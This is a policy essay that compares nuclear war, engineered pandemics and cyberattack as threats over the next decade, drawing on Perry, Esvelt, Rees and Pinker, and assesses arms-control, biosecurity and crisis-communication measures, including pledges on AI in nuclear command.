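William Perry, US defence secretary from 1994 to 1997, feared that a false alarm, or a political miscalculation during a crisis, could start a nuclear war. He did not expect anyone to start one on purpose. Perry (2022), in *Deep Dive*, wrote that the Russians are not suicidal and that deterrence works. But a president who heard that missiles were coming would have perhaps five or ten minutes to decide whether to launch America's land-based missiles, and could not call them back. When Perry was a senior Pentagon official, a watch officer woke him one night because the warning computers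 showed 200 Soviet missiles in flight. The officer had already worked out that the alarm was false and wanted help finding the fault. Finding it took several days.

Perry's example of miscalculation is the Cuban missile crisis. President Kennedy later estimated that the crisis had about a one in three chance of leading to nuclear war. But he did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba also had short-range nuclear weapons ready to use against the invasion his military chiefs were recommending.

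In July 2025, after a conference at the University of Chicago, 13 Nobel laureates and 40 nuclear experts wrote in *The Nobel Laureate Assembly Declaration for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025) that of all the world's problems, "there is only one challenge that could end civilization in an afternoon". A year later, a second assembly of laureates met at the Pope's summer residence and warned about the use of AI in nuclear command and control, according to IPPNW's *Global Nobel Laureates Call for the Abolition of Nuclear Weapons* (2026).

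This camp can also cite recent events. The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document, and in March President Macron announced that France would enlarge its nuclear arsenal. Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania institute named after a different Perry, describes growing risks and weakening controls in *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026).

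Nuclear war is therefore a strong candidate for the worst thing that could happen tomorrow, but that doesn't make it likely. Perry himself called war by accident or miscalculation unlikely.

### Engineered pathogens, because more people could make them

Only nine governments have nuclear weapons, so deterrence has to work on only a few leaders. But Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, forecast in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) that within a decade, tens of thousands of skilled people would have access to the information needed to start a pandemic alone. Nobody could watch or deter all of them, and a contagious disease would spread without further help.

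In the Asterisk interview *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic*, Esvelt applies the computer security rule that a system vulnerable to accidents is helpless against a deliberate attack. He thinks Covid-19 was an accident of some kind, natural or not, and that a deliberate release would be worse.

Toby Ord also ranks pathogens above nuclear war. According to a summary of Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, he estimates a 1 in 30 chance of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics within a century, more than thirty times his estimate for nuclear war and more than three hundred times the 1 in 10,000 he gives for natural pandemics. In *The Precipice revisited* (2024), Ord thought nuclear risk had since grown because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a possible new arms race. His view of pandemics was more mixed, because Covid-19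 had exposed weak institutions but also sped up vaccine development.

Ord's ranking covers a century and counts only catastrophes from which humanity would never recover, so it does not directly answer the question about the next ten years. Someone could accept both of his figures and still think that nuclear war is more likely to kill a hundred million people by 2036.

Esvelt's forecast is closer to the right period, but it concerns access to information, which sceptics think is easier to get than practical skill, and it doesn't address motive. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the risk researcher David Manheim says people should first ask why there is so little terrorism. His answer is that most people don't want to commit it, and the few who do rarely have the expertise for a biological attack. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, worries that AI will give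 such people the skill they lack. If Amodei is right, the world has been protected so far because few people have both the motive and the skill, and that may not last.

### Cyberattack, because it is already happening

The best reason for ranking cyberattacks first is that they are the only one of the three threats people face every day. This autumn's rise in attacks by people using AI strengthens that case. A government that ranks dangers by how likely they are to harm its citizens this year has little reason to rank nuclear war first.

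In March 2013 James Clapper, then the US director of national intelligence, listed cyber threats ahead of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction in his annual assessment for Congress. But he wrote in the same assessment that there was only a "remote chance" of a major cyberattack causing long and widespread disruption to American infrastructure in the next two years. His order therefore can't have meant that cyberattack was the threat most likely to cause a global catastrophe.

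The investor Warren Buffett went further in 2017 and called cyberattack "the number one problem with mankind". Few people who study global catastrophes agree. *Governments need to take urgent action against global catastrophic risks* (2019), from the University of Cambridge, lists the main dangers its researchers identified, including nuclear weapons, pandemics and the misuse of biotechnology and AI. Cyberattack is not on the list, although Martin Rees, who co-founded the researchers' centre, mentioned "cyber" in his comment on the report.

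### Rees, and the case for looking at the links

Rees told Physics Today in 2026 that his worst fears are an engineered pandemic and a breakdown of the global electricity and internet networks. A small group, or even one person, might cause either. In *The Twenty-First Century*, an essay written during the Covid-19 pandemic, he wrote that "the global village will have its village idiots, and they'll have global range". He expected this to become a problem within ten or fifteen years.

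He agrees with Esvelt about pathogens, but he fears cyberattacks for a different reason than Clapper does. He worries less about current thefts and disruptions than about a much larger failure that hasn't happened yet. On the podcast Keen On America, he said society could collapse within "two or three days" if the networks failed. Past blackouts give little reason to expect a collapse that fast. Puerto Rico's society did not collapse during the long blackout after Hurricane Maria, although the island had outside help.

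Rees worries less about nuclear weapons partly because others can detect someone building one. This is a good reason to fear new biological attackers more than new nuclear ones, but it doesn't reduce the danger from the twelve thousand warheads that already exist.

Other researchers think the links between threats matter more than any single threat. The Chicago physicist Daniel Holz told Physics Today that the danger from AI is generally "AI plus something else", such as nuclear command and control or infrastructure. The board that sets the Doomsday Clock made a similar argument about politics in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in January 2026. It wrote that the rise of autocracies, though not an existential threat in itself, is a "threat accelerant" because it makes governments less accountable and less willing to cooperate.

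On this view, a ranking of separate threats can mislead even if every number in it is correct. A government that used such a ranking to set its budget, for instance, might spend too little on the computer security that helps prevent false nuclear warnings. The argument is weakened by the fact that nobody has measured how much of the total danger comes from links between threats. Anyone who considers these links the greatest danger would have reason to reconsider if good studies found that breaking the most important ones would remove only a few percent of the total danger.

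### Are all three dangers overstated?

Steven Pinker and John Mueller think people exaggerate these dangers, for somewhat different reasons. Pinker has documented long declines in violence, poverty and disease, and thinks the news hides them by reporting the worst events of each day. He also thinks pessimists have an unfair advantage in public debate because they sound responsible, while optimists sound naive. He argues that predictions of doom are easy to make and have all been wrong so far. One of his examples is the "Y2K bug", a fault that some people feared would cripple the world's computers on 1 January 2000. This is one of his weaker examples, because companies and governments had spent years correcting their programs, and nobody knows what would have happened otherwise.

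Mueller has argued since the 1980s that nuclear weapons matter less than people think. In *Atomic Obsession* (2010) he applied the argument to terrorists, who he thought would have to overcome about twenty obstacles to set off a nuclear bomb. If they had an even chance at each one, they would succeed about once in a million attempts. This result depends heavily on the assumed odds. A group with a 90 percent chance at each step would succeed about 12 percent of the time. Still, Mueller's method is a useful check on scenarios in which every step of a plot succeeds.

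In *Overblown* (2006), Mueller pointed out that international terrorism had killed about as many Americans since the late 1960s as lightning had, even counting the attacks of 11 September 2001. Rees objects that such comparisons overlook rare extreme events, which account for most of the expected harm from pandemics and cyberattacks. Similarly, one stock market crash can wipe out many years of gains, so an average taken over a period without a crash understates the risk.

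Pinker agrees that wars and pandemics have a "thick tail", meaning that extreme cases are unlikely but not astronomically so. He and Rees disagree about how unlikely these cases are, and they bet money on it.

### The bet between Rees and Pinker

Rees made his prediction on Long Bets, a website where people wager on the future and the winnings go to charity. It was that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in one event within a six-month period starting by 31 December 2020. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. He said that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological disaster. Pinker took the other side of the bet in 2017, for $400. He argued that very few people want senseless destruction, and that only a fraction of those have the skill and discipline to engineer a pathogen.

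Covid-19 caused far more than a million casualties before the bet's deadline. But the bet excluded natural pandemics, so Rees had won only if the virus came from a laboratory rather than from animals. In *Wagering on catastrophe* (Rees and Pinker, 2021), the two say they discussed this in the first week of January 2021, when most experts favoured an animal origin. Pinker could have tried to claim the money, but they immediately agreed to wait for better evidence.

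In 2022 they settled on a rule, which the science writer Matt Ridley describes in *Wuhan wager*. Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, at least two of 11 named public health agencies had stated that the pandemic more likely than not began in a laboratory. The rule came from a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, where 579 forecasters put the chance of this happening at about 2 percent. They were predicting what agencies would announce, not what happened in Wuhan. Ridley, who thinks the virus came from a laboratory, complained that most of the agencies would never take a position.

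The deadline passed without two such statements, so Pinker won under the rule. Shortly before the deadline, both men were leaning towards a laboratory origin, which would have made Rees the winner. Rees told Ridley that the odds had "tilted" that way, and Pinker, though unsure, put the chance at 60 percent. Pinker (2024), in *The inside story of my Covid bio bet*, accepted that his win did not resolve the scientific question of Covid's origin.

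The origin of COVID-19 is still unresolved. In Good Judgment's *Superforecasting COVID Origins* (2024), a group of superforecasters gave a natural origin a 74 percent chance. In January 2025, the CIA judged with low confidence that a laboratory origin was more likely. In *COVID's origins*, an article in *Nature*, members of the World Health Organization's advisory group still favored an animal origin.

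Proof of a laboratory accident would be a strong reason to take biological dangers more seriously, because it would mean people had already caused a global catastrophe by Bostrom and Cirkovic's measure. It would be weaker evidence for Esvelt's main fear, since an accident at a large institute shows little about what a lone attacker could do, and the virus might have been a natural one that scientists had collected.

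A clear win for Pinker would have been weaker evidence than a clear win for Rees. Suppose, with invented figures, that Rees had given the disaster a 50 percent chance and Pinker 5 percent. Pinker would then have given a 95 percent chance that no disaster would happen, and Rees 50 percent, so its absence would favour Pinker's estimate by only about two to one, while a disaster would favour Rees's by ten to one.

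### How the ranking changes with the measure

The numbers in this table are invented and are not estimates of the real risks. Each threat can cause one of three events in the next ten years, killing 1,000 people, 100 million people, or all eight billion.

| | Chance of 1,000 deaths | Chance of 100 million deaths | Chance of extinction | Chance of any of the three | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
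| Cyberattack | 50% | 0.01% | 0 | 50% | 10,500 |
| Engineered pathogen | 5% | 1% | 0.01% | 6% | 1.8 million |
| Nuclear weapons | 1% | 2% | 0.001% | 3% | 2.1 million |

The expected number of deaths is each event's chance multiplied by its death toll, added up across all the events. For nuclear weapons, a 2 percent chance of 100 million deaths adds 2 million expected deaths, a 0.001 percent chance of eight billion adds 80,000, and the smallest event adds only ten.

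Of the dangers in this table, cyberattack is the most likely to happen, nuclear war has the highest expected deaths, and the pathogen has the highest chance of causing extinction. People who agree on all the numbers can still disagree about which danger is greatest, because they may be using different measures.

The ranking by expected deaths is also sensitive to the probability estimates. If the chance of the large nuclear war were 1 percent instead of 2, its expected deaths would fall to about 1.1 million and the pathogen would rank first. Published estimates for the same event often differ by much more than a factor of two.

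Links between the threats can also change the ranking. Suppose that cyberattacks would set off a fifth of the nuclear events in the table. If we count those deaths under cyberattack instead, the cyberattack total rises about fortyfold, to roughly 430,000, and the nuclear total falls to about 1.7 million, below the pathogen's. The total number of deaths is the same under either method. This is the best argument for not taking a ranking of separate threats too seriously.

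Pinker and Mueller might divide every chance in the table by a hundred. The three threats would still rank in the same order by expected deaths or by extinction risk, but all three might then be less urgent than a problem such as malaria.

### How likely, or how bad?

The 2019 Cambridge list described the likelihood of a global catastrophe in the next twenty years as uncertain, but treated the possible severity as reason enough for governments to act. People who rank cyberattack first usually do so because it happens often. Both are sensible ways to set priorities, and a government can prepare for rare disasters while also dealing with common crimes.

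Evidence could still bring the two sides closer. People who fear that today's cyberattacks will lead to a catastrophe should worry less if attacks keep multiplying for several years while deaths and long outages stay rare. The evidence so far is closer to this pattern. But if one attack kept the power off across several countries for weeks and researchers counted thousands of extra deaths, those who dismiss cyberattacks as a nuisance should reconsider.

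### Counting deaths, or counting extinction?

In the 2022 forecasting tournament, whether natural or engineered pathogens ranked as the greater danger depended on the measure. Superforecasters thought a natural pathogen was slightly more likely than an engineered one to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (1 percent versus 0.8 percent). *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that they thought an engineered pathogen was much more likely to cause extinction (0.01 percent versus 0.0018 percent).

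This division is partly about values. Someone who cares about all the people who might live in the future will count extinction as far worse than eight billion deaths, but no experiment can determine how much worse it is. Counting it as ten times worse in the invented table raises the pathogen's total to 9 million but the nuclear total only to 2.8 million.

We can use evidence to learn how much it matters which criterion we use to rank threats. If researchers showed that isolated populations would almost certainly survive even the worst disease and could rebuild, someone who ranks threats by their risk of extinction would have less reason to put pathogens first. Better models of nuclear winter could strengthen or weaken that person's reasons for doing so.

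### Today's danger, or tomorrow's?

Perry's case rests largely on existing weapons, and Esvelt's on a number that is growing. Rees likewise writes, in the preface to the collection edited by Beard and colleagues, that engineered pandemics and massive cyberattacks are becoming more likely and potentially more severe.

A steady danger can be greater over ten years than a fast-growing one that overtakes it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one danger has a 0.2 percent chance of striking each year, while another starts at 0.05 percent and doubles every three years. The growing danger catches up in the seventh year and is twice as large by the tenth, but over the whole decade the steady danger is slightly more likely to strike, at 2 percent compared with about 1.7 percent. If the doubling continued, the growing danger would have about a 16 percent chance of striking in the following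 decade, compared with 2 percent for the steady one. Perry's camp and Esvelt's may therefore disagree partly because they are looking different distances ahead.

It would be most useful to measure how fast the danger from pathogens is growing. Researchers could repeat the 2025 trial with current AI models, using harmless stand-in tasks and including people with some training as well as novices. If AI still made little difference, those who share Esvelt's view should expect slower growth. If many more people succeeded, Perry's supporters should accept that pathogens might overtake nuclear war sooner than they thought. The nuclear danger may not be steady either, now that New START has expired and several states are enlarging their arsenals.

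### What do 81 years without nuclear war prove?

The laureates in Chicago wrote that "time and the law of probability are not on our side" and that without sustained efforts to prevent nuclear war, luck would certainly run out. In *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn, 2026), the Harvard nuclear policy scholar Matthew Bunn argues similarly but more carefully that even a yearly chance of one in a thousand adds up over the long term.

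A small yearly risk of nuclear war accumulates over centuries, but this has little bearing on the next ten years. If the risk is one in a thousand each year, the chance of nuclear war is about 1 percent over a decade and 10 percent over a century, and it takes almost 700 years to reach 50 percent. Someone can therefore believe that nuclear war is nearly certain eventually and still think that a pathogen is the greater danger before 2036.

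People who find the 81 years reassuring face a different objection. Cirkovic, Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out in 2010 that people can only look back on a history that left them alive. Nobody could find a disaster that killed everyone in their own past, so a clean record is poor evidence that such disasters are unlikely. They called this effect the "anthropic shadow". It matters less for nuclear war than for extinction, because most nuclear wars would leave billions of people alive to record them.

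New information about past crises could change minds on both sides. American officials learned only in 1992 that Soviet forces in Cuba had short-range nuclear warheads during the crisis thirty years earlier, and many concluded that it had been more dangerous than they had thought. Mueller would have reason to raise his estimate if the archives of other nuclear states held several more such surprises. Perry's supporters would also have reason to lower theirs if those archives showed that several independent checks had still stood between each false alarm and a launch. Bunn adds that in 2022 American agencies estimated a 50 percent chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. Russian records of what Putin intended would be better evidence than another decade without a war, but they are unlikely to become public soon.

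## Do measures against one threat help against the others?

A few measures help against more than one of these threats, but most existing international rules cover only one kind of weapon. The rules also differ in whether anyone can check that governments obey them. Governments would not need to agree on which threat is greatest if the same measures worked against all three.

### What rules exist?

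Nuclear weapons have the strictest rules. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency check that they aren't diverting nuclear material to make bombs. New START also allowed the United States and Russia to inspect each other up to 18 times a year, and inspectors could choose a missile and count the warheads on it. Both sides stopped these inspections in March 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic, almost six years before the treaty expired, and Russia later refused to resume them.

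Israel and the United States said they attacked Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025 to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. SIPRI (2026) concludes that the attacks undermined that goal by ending continuous international monitoring of the facilities.

New limits on nuclear weapons seem unlikely soon. The day after the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, saw no grounds for early disarmament talks with the United States and China, according to RT's *Рябков* (2026). Perry World House doubts that governments can adapt the Cold War model of arms control, built for two superpowers, to three.

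The Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons and has 190 member states, but it has no inspectors. Negotiators spent years drafting an inspection system until the United States rejected the text in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and could expose commercial and defence secrets. Members are supposed to send yearly declarations about their laboratories and outbreaks, but many don't. SIPRI reports that a working group moved from general debate to drafting specific measures in 2025, but procedural disputes kept it from adopting a final report. The United States has invited other countries to join an initiative that would use AI to help verify compliance.

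On 7 December 2026, as the working group met again, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told it that the convention still had no way to verify compliance and no permanent body to assess new science, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

The rules for cyberspace are weaker still. In 2015 experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven voluntary norms. One is that states should not knowingly damage infrastructure that provides services to the public. The UN General Assembly endorsed the norms on 23 December 2015, the same day that hackers cut off electricity in Ukraine. In July 2025 UN members agreed to replace their temporary working groups on the subject with a permanent forum, but the norms remain voluntary and no inspectors check whether states follow them.

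### Why are missiles easier to check than microbes or code?

| | Long-range missiles | Biological laboratories | Malicious software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where an inspector would look | Dozens of known bases | Thousands of laboratories | Almost any computer |
| What satellites show | Silos, submarines in port, bombers | Only the buildings | Nothing |
| Legitimate uses | Few apart from deterrence | Medicine, farming, research | Some of the same tools test security |
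| Could a small violation matter? | Rarely | Yes | Yes |

If Russia had hidden ten warheads beyond the 1,550 that New START allowed, the United States would have been hardly less safe. Inspectors therefore only had to find cheating large enough to change the military balance, and random visits are a good way to do that. If a country hid extra missiles at five of its 50 missile bases, inspectors who visited ten bases at random would have a 69 percent chance of visiting at least one of the five.

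If a country had 5,000 laboratories and one was working on a weapon, inspectors who visited ten at random would have a 0.2 percent chance of visiting that one. Even if they did, they might see only equipment that a vaccine maker would also own.

Chemical weapons are an intermediate case. The Chemical Weapons Convention has its own inspectors, who verified in 2023 that its members had destroyed every stockpile they had declared. But SIPRI notes that the inspectors also thought they had verified the end of Syria's programme by 2016, and investigations later proved that Syria had used chemical weapons several times since 2014. Inspection worked much better for what governments declared than for what they hid. Governments could hide a biological programme more easily than a chemical one, because it does not need large stockpiles.

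Inspections pose an additional problem for cyber weapons, because a government that shows one to inspectors also reveals how to block it, whereas showing them a missile reveals little more than how many it has.

Biological inspections might be worthwhile even if they missed many violations. Secrecy already hampers weapons programmes, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found, and a government that feared inspectors would have to isolate its scientists even more. Inspections would be most useful against a large programme like the Soviet one and would do almost nothing about a lone attacker.

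### Does talking in a crisis help?

Crisis communication is probably the cheapest measure that could help with all three threats. A government that can reach its rival quickly can explain a rocket launch, deny a cyberattack or share what it knows about an outbreak. During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and the two governments set up a direct line the following year.

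The United States and the Soviet Union used their hotline during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, the United States sent aircraft towards it and told Moscow that they were going to help the ship, not to join the war. In 1987 the two countries agreed to create Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in their capitals, an agreement Croucher contrasts with the vaguer promise of dialogue at Shenzhen. In 2013 Washington and Moscow agreed to use the centres for cyber incidents too, and in 2016 the United States used them to warn Russia about interference in the American election.

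Other rivals have similar links. Senior Indian and Pakistani officers arranged the ceasefire of May 2025 by telephone. But these links work only if both sides answer, and China's defence minister declined a call from his US counterpart after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

These cases show that governments use such links and sometimes settle things through them, but not how many wars the links have prevented, since nobody knows what would have happened without them. A call also can't settle a dispute over the facts. If a government denies releasing a disease, the other side will still want evidence because the denial may be a lie.

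For outbreaks, the World Health Organization's rules require governments to report a possible international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. The United States has left the organisation, so the system now depends partly on informal contacts with one of the countries best able to investigate an outbreak.

### Public health, backup power and food

Stronger public health helps most against disease, whatever its origin. In 2022 the World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated that the world needed to spend about $31 billion a year to prepare for pandemics. If a pandemic as costly as Covid-19 (about $13.8 trillion) has a 2.6 percent chance of happening each year, roughly what the disaster model implied, the expected loss is about $360 billion a year. The spending would pay for itself if it prevented about 9 percent of that loss, even without counting the lives saved. It is not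 certain to prevent that much, because countries that scored well on preparedness did not reliably do better against Covid-19.

Some of the benefits would carry over to the other threats. Teams that vaccinate children and keep water clean would be badly needed after a nuclear war, at least in places that had not been bombed. Better disease detection would make it easier to refute a false accusation of biological attack. Hospitals that practise working on paper would cope better with ransomware, whether or not there was an epidemic.

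Backup power and communications are useful in even more situations. A hospital generator works the same way after a cyberattack, a storm or a distant nuclear explosion, as long as someone can deliver fuel. The US National Institute of Building Sciences estimated in 2019 that strengthening utilities and transport links saved about $4 for every dollar spent. That study covered floods, earthquakes and similar hazards, which happen often enough to measure the savings. The estimate is some evidence that the spending would be sensible even if no catastrophe ever came, but little evidence of how much it would help in a months-long cyberattack.

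Food reserves help whenever trade stops. Switzerland requires companies to hold several months' supply of staple foods, fuel and medicines. Consumers pay for this, at perhaps ten to twenty Swiss francs each per year. A reserve like this could get a country through a pandemic that closed ports or a cyberattack that stopped payments.

Whether food reserves would be enough after a nuclear war depends on how much soot reached the stratosphere. In the smallest war that Xia and colleagues modelled, the calories in the world's crops fell by an average of 7 percent over five years, a total loss of about four months of production. The world normally carries over enough grain for three to four months, though China holds a large share of it. Stocks could therefore cover most of the loss if governments shared them. In the largest war, harvests would fall by about 90 percent in both the third and fourth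 years. The loss in those two years alone would exceed 21 months of production, far more than any existing reserve could cover, so people would need the emergency foods that Jehn and others want governments to prepare.

### Measures that help with one threat

Warhead limits reduce the damage a nuclear war could do but have no direct effect on biological or cyber threats. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 today. Treaties set some of the limits, but the reduction was also due to the end of the Cold War, which made both sides willing to accept them.

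Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association proposes that the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain freeze the size of their nuclear forces and promise not to put more warheads on existing missiles. Satellites could verify much of the freeze, because new silos and submarines are hard to hide. Warheads are hidden inside the missile's nose, so verifying the promise about them would take inspections like those the United States and Russia no longer have.

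DNA screening applies only to biological threats. It means that companies that make DNA to order for researchers check what each customer has ordered, and who the customer is, before shipping it. Most large companies already do this voluntarily. In 2024 the US government told researchers with federal grants to buy only from companies that screen, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise the policy. The main argument for requiring screening by law is that firms and their customers bear the cost, and they have little reason to pay for a benefit that goes to everyone.

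Nobody has measured how many attacks screening has prevented, and the number may be zero so far. Screening also needs constant upkeep. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI-designed proteins had exposed gaps in screening software, and that the team had worked with the software's makers to close most of them before publishing. Sceptics who think skill is the main barrier may see screening as one more obstacle for people who would fail anyway, but it is cheap, and it is worth more if AI is lowering the other barriers.

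Repairing software flaws has a better record. Microsoft released a fix two months before WannaCry disrupted hospitals in England in 2017, and it protected the hospitals that had installed it. The NCSC also found that ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly all of this autumn's AI-assisted attacks. These categories are not strict, since a hospital that avoids ransomware can treat more patients in an epidemic.

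### When a measure makes another danger worse

The United States used eight-inch floppy disks in part of its nuclear command system until 2019. The equipment was slow and spare parts were scarce, but hackers had little chance of reaching it over the internet. In 2025, the Congressional Budget Office expected the United States to spend $79 billion over ten years on modernising nuclear command, communications and early warning. Newer systems can carry more information and keep working when one part fails, but they contain far more software that can have flaws. Leaving old equipment in place isn't safe either, as the faulty chip of 1980 showed. Old and new equipment can fail in different ways, and keeping some simple, separate backup reduces both risks.

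Secrecy can protect a weapons system or a dangerous research result, but it also delays warnings about disease. During the First World War, censors in several countries held back news of the influenza epidemic. Newspapers in neutral Spain reported it freely, which is how the disease came to be called Spanish flu. Governments can also have economic reasons to keep quiet. After scientists in South Africa quickly reported the Omicron variant of Covid-19 in November 2021, other countries banned flights from the region. A government that also feared being accused of making biological weapons would have even more reason to delay reporting an outbreak.

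Missile defence could save a city from an accidental launch or a small North Korean attack. Against a large nuclear power, it can weaken deterrence. For example, one country might have 300 missiles and a rival that can shoot down 30. If the country fires all its missiles, 270 get through, and the defence hardly matters. But if the rival strikes first and destroys 270 on the ground, it can shoot down the remaining 30 and escape retaliation. The country may therefore see the defence as preparation for a first strike, and build more missiles or put those it has on higher alert.

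This concern led the United States and the Soviet Union to limit missile defences by treaty in 1972. The United States left that treaty in 2002, and Trump announced a much larger defence, now called Golden Dome, in January 2025. Perry World House lists Golden Dome among the signs that nuclear-armed states are investing in deterrence rather than cooperation. It is doubtful that the system will work well enough to threaten Russia's or China's ability to retaliate, but their military planners have to prepare years in advance for the possibility that it will.

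### A promise to stay out of nuclear command systems

A pledge not to interfere with nuclear command and control would directly address the link between cyberattack and nuclear war. Richard Danzig, the former US Navy secretary who studied Aum Shinrikyo, proposed in 2014 that nuclear powers agree to stay out of each other's command networks. The idea is attractive because every nuclear-armed state has an interest in its rivals not panicking. No such agreement is publicly known.

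Promises not to interfere have a precedent in American and Soviet arms treaties, which from 1972 forbade each side to interfere with the satellites the other used to check compliance. New START repeated this rule, which has lapsed with the treaty. A similar promise about networks would be harder to check, because a government can usually tell when its satellite has stopped working but may never notice an intruder in its network.

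Each government could look for violations in its own networks, so the pledge would not need foreign inspectors. But finding nothing would not prove that nobody was there, and a third country could plant software to make a rival appear to have broken the pledge. The parties would also have to decide which networks the pledge covered, which entanglement makes difficult. A government that listed its nuclear networks would be telling its rivals where to look, but without a list, each side could interpret the pledge as it liked.

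Spying is even harder to deal with. If the pledge banned only attacks, a government could mistake spying for preparation for an attack. If it banned all intrusion, governments would give up information that might reassure them nobody was preparing to launch. Most of the war-game teams that could disable the enemy's nuclear command with a cyber weapon tried to do so after an invasion, which suggests many leaders would be tempted to break the pledge in the situation it was meant for.

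The pledge might still have a modest benefit in peacetime, even without verification. Officials who had to square each operation with their president's promise might approve fewer of them, which would leave less foreign software for a rival to discover in a crisis.

A narrower rule has existed since 1971, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with their missile-warning systems if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war. Extending this duty to China would be easier than banning intrusion, because a government would only have to report what it had found and ask for an explanation.

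### What followed the 2024 statement on human control?

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time American and Chinese leaders had said this together. The statement was one sentence in the two governments' accounts of the meeting, and it neither defined control nor provided a way to check compliance.

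AI was on the agenda again when Xi visited the White House in September 2026 (Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). In November, negotiators from the United States, China and Russia were reportedly discussing a joint commitment to restrict AI in nuclear arsenals. *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (The Moscow Times, 2026), which relays a South China Morning Post report, describes this as one of the few subjects left after the war in Ukraine and North Korea's weapons had largely dropped off the summit agenda.

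None of the main promises Reuters lists from the 19 November declaration concern AI. Trump said only that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work.

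Bessent's version covers far more decisions than the 2024 statement, but its wording is weaker, because a person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it. Even control may mean little if a president has five minutes to approve a computer's recommendation and no time to ask the reasons for it. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) therefore calls for agreements that turn the general principle into operational safeguards. One might be a rule that officers must always be able to see the separate sensor readings behind an AI system's assessment, since conflicts between readings helped people recognise the false alarm of 1980.

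Perry World House observes that governments have readily disavowed letting AI launch nuclear weapons but have not formally committed to renouncing it. It is still hopeful about agreements on AI. Armed forces adopt new technology much more slowly than companies develop it, so rules agreed now could still shape military systems that will keep changing for years. Companies have also published some of their standards and testing methods, which negotiators can refer to without revealing secret programmes.

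A rival still couldn't verify such rules by looking at a missile from space. But both governments have reason to obey them, because neither wants to lose control of its own weapons. This makes the principle easier to agree on than a warhead limit, but it also means a formal agreement might change less than one would hope.

### Where does money achieve most?

People who favour specialist measures argue that a programme aimed at one danger can reduce it much more than a broad programme that costs the same. In an invented example, nuclear war and engineered disease each cause an expected two million deaths a decade. A programme that cuts only the nuclear risk, by 10 percent, prevents 200,000 expected deaths, while one that costs the same and cuts both risks by 3 percent prevents 120,000.

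Small specialist budgets strengthen this argument, because extra money usually achieves most where there is little of it. The Biological Weapons Convention has such a budget, as Ord pointed out. Money for work on nuclear risks has also become scarcer. The MacArthur Foundation, long one of the largest private funders in the field, announced in 2021 that it would leave.

Supporters of broader measures reply that nobody knows the percentages. A food reserve or a better disease laboratory is useful even if the experts have ranked the threats wrongly, and both also help in ordinary years. A country can build them without anyone else's consent, whereas a warhead limit needs a rival's agreement, and more spending won't produce a successor to New START if Russia won't negotiate.

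This reply works better for public health and backup power, which bring regular benefits, than for foods that people would need only after a catastrophe. It also depends on the broad programme really affecting each threat. Khotcholava (2026) argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that even biological measures must cover threats as different as AI-enabled risks and attacks on agriculture. A programme meant to cover nuclear and cyber threats as well could easily spend its money on coordination.

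In 1991 the US Congress began paying to dismantle and secure weapons in the collapsing Soviet Union, under a law sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. The programme helped to deactivate more than 7,600 nuclear warheads, and also paid to destroy chemical weapons and secure dangerous pathogens. Nuclear engineers and biologists did separate jobs, but one office could move money between them. Russia might have dismantled some of the weapons anyway, so not all of the reduction can be credited to the programme. The biological work also had an unexpected drawback, because Russia used the programme's support for Ukrainian laboratories in its accusations of 2022.
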